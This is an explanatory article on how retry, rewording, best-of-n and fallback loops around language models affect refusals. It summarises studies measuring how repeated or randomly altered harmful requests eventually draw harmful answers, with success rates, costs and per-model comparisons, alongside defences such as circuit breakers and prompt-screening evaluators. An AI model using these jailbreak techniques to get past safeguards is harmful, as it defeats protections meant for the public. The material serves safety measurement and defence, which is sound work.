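# Retry and self-correction loops and the refusals of language models

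## Refusals, scaffolds and the loops around them

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train their large language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Most businesses use these models through other software, which writes the prompts, reads the outputs and often tries again when an output is unusable. This software can treat a refusal as another unusable output. Can a system then comply with requests that its model usually refuses, only because the software tries again?

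Repeating a harmful request, without any trick wording, can be enough to get a harmful answer from at least one older model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. When the model answered each request once, none of its answers counted as harmful under the researchers' most demanding test. When it answered each request 100 times, with the wording unchanged, half of the requests got at least one answer that counted as harmful under the same test. The exact share is uncertain because another language model graded the answers, and the researchers did not check its grades against human ones.

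From here on, a *refusal* is an output in which a model, or a safety classifier attached to it, declines a request. *Harmful compliance* is an answer that gives substantive help with a request the model should have refused. An *attempt* is one sampled output for one request, whether or not the request has been reworded since the previous attempt.

### Sampling and temperature

Asking a language model the same question again can matter only if the answer can differ, and it usually can. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model turns these scores into a probability distribution and draws the next token from it at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this sampling as the ordinary reason the same question gets different replies.

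A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose only two tokens can open a reply, one starting a refusal and the other an answer, and the refusal token scores 3 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the reply starts as an answer about 4.7% of the time. This falls to about 2.3% at 0.8, the default in the program that Nguyen and colleagues used to run Llama 2, and to 0.25% at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token, so the reply always starts as a refusal.

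Commercial services give varying replies even at temperature 0. The main cause, according to a Thinking Machines passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is the changing load on the servers. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are using the service, and the results of the arithmetic differ very slightly with batch size. That difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Temperature 0 greatly reduces the variation between attempts, but on a hosted service it does not guarantee that a second attempt repeats the first.

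### Two kinds of refusal

The model writes some refusals itself, apologising or explaining why it will not help. Others come from a safety classifier, a separate system that reads the request, or the answer as it is generated, and stops it. Users may not notice the difference, but the proportions vary widely between products. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026. Anthropic's input classifier stopped 794 prompts before they reached Claude Opus 5, and the model wrote refusals to another 790. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had 146 such blocks and 1,029 written refusals. The input classifier blocked none of the prompts sent to Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5.

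Software can recognise a classifier's refusal much more easily than one the model writes. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of its developer documentation, explains that when a classifier stops a response, the response includes a field giving "refusal" as the reason it ended. A refusal the model writes arrives as ordinary text, just as a helpful answer does, so the program has to interpret the prose. Looking for stock phrases of apology is simple but works badly. This method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate on Jordan's prompts at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% by the agreed verdict of two judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusing phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the method undercounted refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

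Retrying also affects the two kinds of refusal differently. A new attempt samples the model's words again, so a written refusal may not recur. A classifier that reads only the request receives the same text each time, so its verdict should rarely change. Anthropic accordingly warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. However, UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the manual for an agent that Britain's AI Security Institute publishes for testing models, describes an option to retry after a filter has stopped an output, on the grounds that some requests may lie near the filter's decision boundary.

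### Scaffolds and five kinds of loop

The software that retries a model's output is part of a *scaffold*, the code around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and handles its outputs. The model itself only produces text. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes the scaffold as sending the user's request to the model, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output, and feeding the results back so that the model can continue. Any loop in a scaffold needs a *retry condition*, a test for whether an output has failed and should be attempted again. Five kinds of loop matter for refusals, and they differ in their retry condition and in how much of the failed attempt is passed back to the model.

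The simplest loop resends the same request. It usually runs when a connection drops or a server is overloaded, but a developer can also set it to run after a refusal. The model receives the same input each time, with no sign of an earlier attempt.

A rewording loop changes a request and sends it again when the scaffold, or its user, cannot use the output. The rewording can be done by a fixed rule, by hand or with the help of another model. In Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, a comment in the sample code for handling a refusal suggests that the developer consider rephrasing the request. The model normally gets the new wording in place of the old, without the refusal. A practical reason for this is that, according to Anthropic, a conversation will keep producing refusals until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that Anthropic's classifiers refused.

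In *best-of-n*, the scaffold samples *n* outputs and keeps the one that scores highest, or the first that passes a test. The scaffold may request all *n* at the start, without waiting for a failure, and the model generates each output independently of the others. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 open coding agents, gives the example of Agentless, which by default generates 20 candidate repairs for a bug independently and picks one by majority vote.

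In *self-correction*, the model produces an output, a tool or a model criticises it, and the model revises it in response. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) studies the version common in programming, where a compiler error or a failing test triggers another round and the error message goes into the next prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this cycle of generating, checking and retrying the simplest and most common loop pattern. Of the five loops, self-correction gives the model the most information about what went wrong.

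*Fallback* sends a request to a different model when the first one has declined it or failed to serve it. Products differ in which of these events triggers the switch. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an automatic fallback that switches models only after a classifier's refusal, not when a server is overloaded. The second model gets the original request. If the classifier interrupted an answer that was already streaming to the user, the second model also gets the partial answer and continues from it. Without streaming, it starts from the beginning.

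Rombaut counted five basic loop structures in the 13 coding agents, and 11 of the agents combined several of them. When one loop runs inside another, the attempts multiply. Pydantic's *Retries*, a guide to a widely used framework for building agents, distinguishes eight layers at which a "retry" can happen, five of them invisible to the model. In its example, the scaffold may ask for a final answer three times, the provider's client library may send each of those requests three times, and the network layer may send each of those twice. One question from a user can then cause 18 requests, or 36 with a fallback to a second model. Most of these layers react to technical errors and would let a refusal through, but a developer who makes refusals a retry condition at more than one layer may get many more attempts than intended.

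### Why software tries again

Developers built these loops to handle the routine failures of calls to language models, not to defeat refusals. The monitoring company Datadog sees the traffic of more than a thousand customers who build on such models, and its *State of AI Engineering* reports that 5% of model calls ended in an error in February 2026. Three in five of those errors occurred because the customer had exceeded the provider's rate limit. In March the error rate was 2%, and rate limits caused nearly a third of the errors. Waiting a moment and sending the same request again is the right response to most failures of this sort.

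Malformed output is another everyday problem. A program may need a date in a particular format, or code that compiles, and the model supplies something close but wrong. Retrying with the error message attached can help a great deal. Kiecker and colleagues ran four repair tools and a plain chat loop with three inexpensive models, and measured the share of tasks completed after each repair. The first repair increased that share by between about 5% and almost tenfold, depending mostly on how much information the tool had given the model at the outset. Repairs after the third or fourth added little.

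The third reason bears directly on safety. A *false refusal* is a refusal of a request that the provider's own policy allows, and false refusals are common in some fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biology questions. On prompts written to be legitimate research requests, the models refused in 845 of 4,226 trials, or 20%, and three models refused more than half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can set off its classifiers. The problem has nearly gone away on XSTest, an older collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, where none of the six models in Jordan's study wrote refusals to more than 2.8% of prompts. On FalseReject, a newer and harder collection, the same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.

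A developer whose biology assistant refuses a fifth of its legitimate users has good reason to retry, but resending the same prompt helps less with refusals than with network errors. Jordan took the prompts that each model had refused, excluded those from the harmful test sets, and sent the rest four more times each. The share that drew a mixture of refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures depend heavily on how one counts replies on which the two judges disagreed. Under the most permissive rule, every model's share rises to between 21.8% and 34.5%, and Jordan advises reading the figures as orders of magnitude. Most refusals of allowed requests therefore seem to be stable, which is part of the appeal of rewording and fallback, since both change something between attempts.

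None of these loops distinguishes false refusals from correct ones unless someone builds that distinction into the retry condition. A loop's effect on harmful requests therefore needs to be measured separately from its effect on legitimate users.

### Counting success over several attempts

Researchers who test safeguards report an *attack success rate*, or ASR: the share of harmful requests on which the model ends up giving a harmful answer. A *judge*, which may be a person or another model, decides which answers count. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make the number of attempts explicit. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge finds harmful compliance in attempt *j* at request *i*, and 0 otherwise. For *K* requests with *N* attempts each,

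ASR@*N* = expected value of (1/*K*) Σᵢ max(*s*ᵢ₁, …, *s*ᵢ*N*)

The maximum is 1 as soon as any one attempt succeeds, so ASR@*N* is the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer in *N* attempts. A test on a finite set of requests estimates it by counting. An invented example with four requests and three attempts at each shows how:

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
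| A | refusal | refusal | harmful answer |
| B | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| C | harmful answer | refusal | refusal |
| D | refusal | harmful answer | refusal |

After one attempt, only one of the four requests, C, has produced a harmful answer, so ASR@1 is 25%. After three attempts, A, C and D have each produced one, and ASR@3 is 75%. The model gives one harmful answer in every column, so the harmful share of all twelve outputs is still 25%. Nguyen and colleagues stress that ASR@*N* counts requests, not responses. It can therefore rise while the model's behaviour on any single attempt stays the same.

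A real loop would stop at the first output it accepts. If it accepted the harmful answers and rejected every refusal, it would need one attempt for C, two for D and three each for A and B, nine in all, and ASR@3 would be the same. The word "attack" is slightly misleading here because the formula doesn't depend on intent. It applies equally to an attacker who tries three times and to a scaffold whose developer set a retry limit for unrelated reasons.

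The measured success rate depends on the judge, especially over many attempts, because each extra output is another chance for the judge to mistakenly label something "harmful". In the experiment with Llama 2, the success rate after 100 attempts was 100% with a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 50% with the more demanding judge. Some of the outputs that only the first judge counted as successes were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

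## Refusal as a probability

The case against retry loops starts from the premise that, for many harmful requests, a model refuses with a probability below one. If a model refused a request every time, retrying would waste time and money but would never produce harmful compliance. A model that refuses 95% of the time will usually refuse on a single attempt, just as a model that always refuses would, so to tell them apart researchers have to send the same request many times and count the refusals.

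### How often the decision changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 876 prompts were plain harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. (A seed is the number that starts the random draws.) Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer with caveats, or full compliance.

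The judge's label changed at least once for 18% of prompts with Gemma, and for 26–28% with each of the other three models. Some of these labels changed only between refusal and a hedged partial answer. Retrying can help most with prompts that get full compliance only some of the time, and these made up 11.4% of prompts on average.

The other 72–82% of prompts never flipped. Most of them received only refusals or partial answers. In 87% of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, none of the 20 answers fully complied. A request with a 1% chance of compliance on each attempt would still produce no compliant answers in 20 attempts about 82% of the time, so a longer test would probably have found more flips.

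The flips were also spread unevenly across topics. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Nearly nine in ten of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Much of the instability therefore came from requests that most people would not consider the most dangerous in these collections.

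The models were less consistent at higher temperatures. When only the seed changed, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, perhaps because more of the answers were incoherent.

Some flips came from the judge rather than the models. At temperature 0, at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 occurred because the judge gave different labels to identical texts. Larsen had a second judge label the answers of two models. Counting only the answers on which both judges agreed reduced the flip rate for those models from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter probably removes some real borderline cases along with the errors, so the true rate may lie between the two figures.

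### How often each attempt fails

A flip rate shows that the chance of compliance is between zero and one for some requests, but not how large it is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) aims to measure the failure rate per attempt. The method borrows from reliability engineering, where engineers run a component under stress until they can estimate how often it fails.

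Broadwater took 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH safety test, and put them to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. A shallow test, meant to resemble ordinary practice, sampled three answers per prompt at temperature 0. The deeper test sampled 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Two of the models had almost the same score in the shallow test, where 1 is perfect, but quite different failure rates over 9,000 answers each at temperature 0:

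| | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the shallow test | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| No explicit refusal, but no direct harmful help | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Incoherent answers | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| All failures | 19.5% | 7.8% |

The totals of 19.5% and 7.8% include evasive answers, which were most of Gemma's failures, and gibberish, which was most of GPT-OSS's. If only harmful answers count, both rates are much lower, but the ratio between them rises from 2.5 to more than four.

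Repetition cannot explain the whole difference between the two tests. More samples make an average more precise, but they do not lower it. Applying the shallow test's scoring rules to the 9,000 Gemma answers gives about 0.88, well below 0.978, so something else must also have differed between the tests. Repetition had a clearer effect on the number of prompts with no failures, which was lower for all four models in the deeper test, as expected if many prompts fail occasionally.

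Higher temperatures did not reliably increase failure rates here either. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the rates of three models barely changed, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to 3%.

### The chance of at least one compliance

Let *p* be the probability that a model complies with a particular request on one attempt. The probability that it does not comply is then 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability that none of *n* attempts succeeds is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

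P(at least one compliance in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1%, three attempts give 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Eighteen attempts, the number in Pydantic's example of nested retries, give about 17%, and 100 attempts give about 63%. The table shows how strongly the result depends on *p*:

| Chance per attempt | 3 attempts | 18 attempts | 100 attempts | Expected attempts to first compliance |
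|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 16.5% | 63.4% | 100 |
| 10% | 27.1% | 85.0% | over 99.9% | 10 |

The last column is 1/*p*, the expected number of attempts until the first compliance. Call this number *E*. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails, leaving an expected *E* more attempts. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. A few very long runs pull up the average. At *p* = 1% it is 100 attempts, but half of all runs would succeed by the 69th.

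As long as *np* is small, the formula gives roughly *np*, so a loop with three attempts nearly triples the risk. Across 100,000 requests, an increase from 1% to about 3% would raise the expected number that end in compliance from 1,000 to about 2,970.

Larsen calculated the expected number of attempts for the 454 combinations of model and prompt that had produced at least one fully compliant answer. The median was two. This sample is skewed toward easy cases, because a request with a compliance rate of 1% would usually have produced no compliant answer in 20 attempts and so been excluded.

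### Very small probabilities

Rarer compliance takes far more samples to find. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plain harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each, at temperature 1. For comparison, they also took one answer per request at temperature 0, known as greedy decoding. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

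| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

So for many requests that these models seem to refuse, the chance of harmful compliance is small but not zero. The exact shares deserve some caution, though, because if a judge wrongly labelled one output in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's outputs. The smaller Llama 2 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues also offers some reassurance, since an informal reading by hand put the success rate after 100 attempts at about 42%, not far below the judge model's 50%.

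Some probabilities are too small to measure even with 10,000 samples. For these, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the frequency of rare events. They changed the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled *k* answers from this altered model, and corrected for the change:

*p* ≈ (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge finds answer *x* harmful and 0 otherwise, *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model produces *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered model used for sampling does. An answer that is much more likely under the altered model than under the original therefore adds very little to the estimate. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot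 use it on commercial models such as Claude or GPT.

For one request, about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability that Llama 3.1 8B would comply was 1.4 in 10 million. An attacker resending that request would need about seven million attempts on average. Even if the probability were one in 10,000, a loop of 18 attempts would succeed only about 0.2% of the time. A nonzero probability matters in practice only if the loop makes enough attempts for success to be likely, or if a great many people use the loop.

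### When another attempt is not a new draw

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of compliance. If every attempt repeated the outcome of the first, the chance of compliance would stay at *p* however large *n* was. Broadwater makes the same assumption but treats it as a practical approximation, since conditions on the provider's servers may affect several attempts at once. The assumption also fails when the model's context includes its earlier attempts, as in self-correction.

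Resending a refused prompt can be almost useless when decoding is nearly deterministic. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared repeated runs under greedy decoding. Only 12–58% of responses were identical from one run to the next, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0–4.3% of cases.

Some commercial models also vary very little at low temperatures. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer survey questions as a given respondent, ten times each at temperature 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on both questions, where 1 is perfect agreement between runs. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. A retry loop around Claude or Gemini would have had few different answers to choose from, though these were survey answers rather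 than refusals.

The same model can refuse at very different rates depending on how users access it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website, but through the API, the interface for developers, it gave the same score every time. Retrying would not have changed the outcome in either setting. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in one round of tests and 3 of 20 in another, and whether it refused varied even at temperature 0. So *p* depends on the model, the request and the rest of the setup, including the system prompt and the sampling settings.

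Caching can also remove the randomness. Some scaffolds save answers and return the saved one when an identical request arrives, so a retry returns the old refusal without calling the model. This differs from the prompt caching that providers offer, which reuses the processing of the input but still samples a new answer.

A classifier that always flags the same text has a similar effect. Then *p* is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. Feng and colleagues allow for such requests in an extension of their statistical model, and mention hard refusals and safety filters as possible causes. Resending is a threat only when the outcome can vary between attempts.

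### Larger and newer models

Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and warns that larger or closed models may be more or less stable. Angell and colleagues also tested only small models, none of which reasons at length before answering. The percentages from either study are not a reliable guide to frontier systems.

There is less evidence on models from 2026, and most of it concerns something slightly different from resending a harmful request. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to single harmful requests at high rates, and that safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of them further. These rates are averages over many requests, so they do not give the probability of a harmless response to any one of them. Jordan repeatedly sent identical prompts to six recent models and found that most refusals were stable, but left out the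 harmful test sets.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study of AI agents that hack computers, found much more variation in refusals by Qwen3.5-122B, a large open model. The model refused in 77 of 124 runs in one experiment, none of 114 in a second, and 327 of 421 in a third. If the runs in the first experiment were independent, three tries would include at least one without a refusal about 76% of the time, though a run without a refusal may still fail as an attack.

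*BLINDSPOT* (2026) is the most direct test of repeated runs with a current commercial model. It tested 13 models as agents with tools while a simulated user tried to get them to break a policy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3% of the test configurations in a single run, and on 8% in at least one of five runs. For the older GPT-4o, the share rose from 23% to 42%. The simulated user adapted to each refusal, so the runs did not simply resend the same messages.

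The formula would predict 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73% for GPT-4o after five runs, based on those single-run averages. The measured figures are much lower because failures were concentrated in certain configurations that failed repeatedly. The formula is correct for one request with its own *p*, but it overestimates the effect of retries when *p* is an average over requests of unequal difficulty.

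## Best-of-n jailbreaking: the experiments

A loop that rewords a request between attempts does more than resample, because each wording has its own probability of compliance. The best-known experiments, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), used very crude rewording: small random changes to harmful requests. With enough attempts, every leading model tested gave a harmful answer to about half or more of the requests. Newer models have since replaced those, so the success rates are out of date. The paper's comparisons that separate the effect of retrying from the effect of rewording are more useful for understanding ordinary retry loops.

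### Up to 10,000 attempts per request

The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, leaving out those that concern copyright or come with extra context. Before each attempt, a program applied *augmentations*, random changes to the form of a request that leave its meaning recognisable. For text, it changed spelling and capitalisation. The target model answered at temperature 1, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful. The program stopped at the first harmful answer or after 10,000 attempts. It did not use the model's replies to choose later augmentations.

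To limit the effect of judge errors, Hughes and colleagues discarded answers that were very short or only restated the request, and read every remaining answer that the judge had flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete, though they describe most of the successes as comprehensive. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

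| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

When the researchers sent each request once without augmentation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one request in 159 (0.6%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. The full attack also succeeded least often against Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though the researchers had switched off Google's optional safety filter.

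The attack was also cheap. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o at about $9, including the judge, and the cost of 10,000 at $866. The $9 is probably too low. It is a hundredth of the larger sum, after rounding, but the program drops each request once it succeeds, so the first hundred attempts cover many more requests than later hundreds do. A real run of 100 attempts should cost more, but probably not enough to deter an attacker.

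Two systems with added defences did better. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. A Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers gave harmful answers to 52% of requests, compared with 94% for a similar Llama model without them. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests against Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with other defences. The researchers raised that to 67% by writing a special system prompt. In nine out of ten of the answers that the judge marked as harmful, Cygnet's defence interrupted the model, but only after it had given some harmful information.

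The approach also worked with images and speech. The researchers drew each request as text in an image and varied its appearance. For speech, they recorded people reading the requests aloud and varied the sound. After 7,200 attempts, the image attack had succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-4o and 33% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, well below the 87% and 77% for text. The speech attack succeeded on 71% of requests with GPT-4o's voice interface and 59% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 48% for text on Gemini. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) add that the attack works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The researchers wrote in a forum post, also titled *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, that they had told other AI companies about the attack through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, before making it public.

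### Trying again without changing anything

To find out how far resending alone would get, Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 1 and compared the results with 500 augmented attempts. Augmentation won easily, but the published figures contain a slip. In their text, the researchers attribute a success rate of 56% to GPT-4o and 68% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their cost table has these the other way round, with 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Sonnet after 500 attempts. The text has probably swapped the two names. The table below corrects this and divides each rate by the advantage the researchers report, which gives an approximate rate for plain resending:

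| Model | 500 augmented attempts | Reported advantage | Implied rate for 500 plain resends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 3.5 times | about 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 22 times | about 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 3.5 times | about 7% |

Resending the same prompt up to 500 times raised the share of requests that Sonnet answered harmfully only from 0.6% to about 2.5%. On GPT-4o, the same loop produced harmful answers to almost a fifth of the requests. That is a lot for a loop that never changes the prompt, though few retry loops would run 500 times.

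*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also found small gains from repeating plain requests to GPT-4o and to Claude Sonnet 4, a successor to the Sonnet model above. Repeating each request up to the study's query limit raised the success rate from 4.6% on a single attempt to 7% for GPT-4o, and from 3.2% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some older models gained much more, with Llama 3 rising from 7% to 22% and GPT-3.5 from 31% to 56%. The 7% for GPT-4o is well below the other study's 19%, perhaps because the two studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts.

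At temperature 0, Hughes and colleagues gained almost nothing from 500 plain resends, except with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the augmented attack still worked. After 10,000 attempts, its success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models. A developer can therefore make plain resending nearly harmless by lowering the temperature, but this protects much less if the loop also changes the wording.

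### Why random changes help

Hughes and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the variance that augmentation adds to the input, not to any property of particular changes. They found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the requests. They also asked the models to describe lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, but the descriptions did not differ in any way that explained the successes.

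A further piece of evidence is that successful prompts often fail when someone sends them again. The researchers report several figures for this, which are easy to confuse:

- In the introduction, they say that a successful prompt works again about 20% of the time, without separating text, images and audio.
- In the experiment itself, they sent each successful prompt another 100 times at temperature 1. It worked 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio.
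- For text, a table breaks this down by model, from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The caption gives averages of 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0, but the entries actually average 29% and 33%.

The 30% for text is therefore about right. Lowering the temperature raises it only slightly on average but has a larger effect on the spread between prompts. At temperature 0, a prompt tends to work either nearly every time or hardly ever.

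Unreliable prompts are less useful to someone who wants a jailbreak to reuse or share, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if every repeat succeeds. A prompt that works 30% of the time would pass all five of five repeats only 0.2% of the time. A retry loop needs just one success, and the same prompt would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.

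The variance explanation needs some qualification, because the wording of an individual prompt clearly matters. A prompt that works again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far better than the plain request, which for most of the 159 requests produced nothing harmful in 500 tries. But the researchers did not find a pattern that would let an attacker pick a good wording in advance. Random search doesn't need one, because it tries many wordings, most of them poor, until one with a reasonable chance succeeds.

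Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured the two sources of variation separately in five small open models. Biroli made 100 random variants of each harmful request and sampled 300 answers to each variant. Most of these experiments added noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, instead of changing letters, but a check with changed letters gave results of the same form. Biroli's formula for the probability that a variant gets a harmful answer is

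*p* = exp(−α − η / *T*)

Here α is the request's basic resistance, η is the extra resistance that a particular variant meets, and *T* is the temperature. The value of η is random and never negative, so no variant can do better than exp(−α). If all variants were equally good, the average would be close to this maximum.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the centre of Biroli's fit gives a maximum success rate of about 63% and an average of about 8% at temperature 1, so the best variants of a typical request are about eight times as likely to succeed as the average one. For Gemma 2 9B, the maximum is about 7% and the average about 5%. A loop around Gemma could therefore do almost as well by resending one noisy variant as by making a new one each time, whereas a loop around Llama would gain a great deal from new variants.

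Fluent rewording can also help when the attacker cannot see the model's replies. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, had a second language model write up to ten prompts for each harmful request, reading the target's reply each time. On Qwen 2.5 7B this succeeded for 74% of requests, compared with 34% for one standard prompt. The researchers then repeated the test on 100 requests with the replies hidden, so that the attacking model knew only that its last prompt had failed, and it still succeeded on 70. Most of the gain seems to have come from trying more wordings, and little from reading the refusals.

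### Requests that resist every model

Some requests needed thousands of attempts and others only a few. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts before the first success and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Repeat runs on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from different models often agreed nearly as closely as rankings from repeat runs on the same model.

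When a system falls back from one model to another, a request that the first model has kept refusing will probably be among the harder ones to jailbreak on the second, because difficulty is largely shared between models. The second model therefore adds fewer new failures than it would if their weak points were unrelated. The number of attempts needed can still differ by orders of magnitude, so falling back to a much weaker model remains risky. The model with circuit breakers had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others, which suggests that this kind of training protects a somewhat different set of requests.

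### Screening the prompt first

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposed an early defence against best-of-n jailbreaking. A model has to understand a scrambled request to give useful help with it, so the researchers reasoned that it could also recognise the request as dangerous. They added an evaluator, a separate call to a language model, to check each prompt before the main model answers. The system blocks the prompt if the evaluator decides that it asks for something dangerous or tries to trick the model.

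The evaluator's verdict can vary from one call to the next, just as a refusal can. The system therefore runs the evaluator five times if it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 25 times if it is the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Each "yes" scores 2 points and each "no" scores −1, and the system blocks the prompt if the total is positive, which takes two "yes" verdicts out of five or nine out of 25. Because this rule leans towards refusal, the repetition helps the defender.

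Armstrong and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts. For three of them, they first either repeated the original attack on Llama 3 8B or generated new augmented prompts by the same method. The repeated attack used 795,000 augmented prompts, of which 3.4% succeeded.

| Prompts | Number | Blocked with Claude | Blocked with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
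| Successful prompts published by Hughes and colleagues | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Augmented prompts that had worked on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Augmented prompts that had failed on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| New augmented prompts | 1,590 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Normal prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

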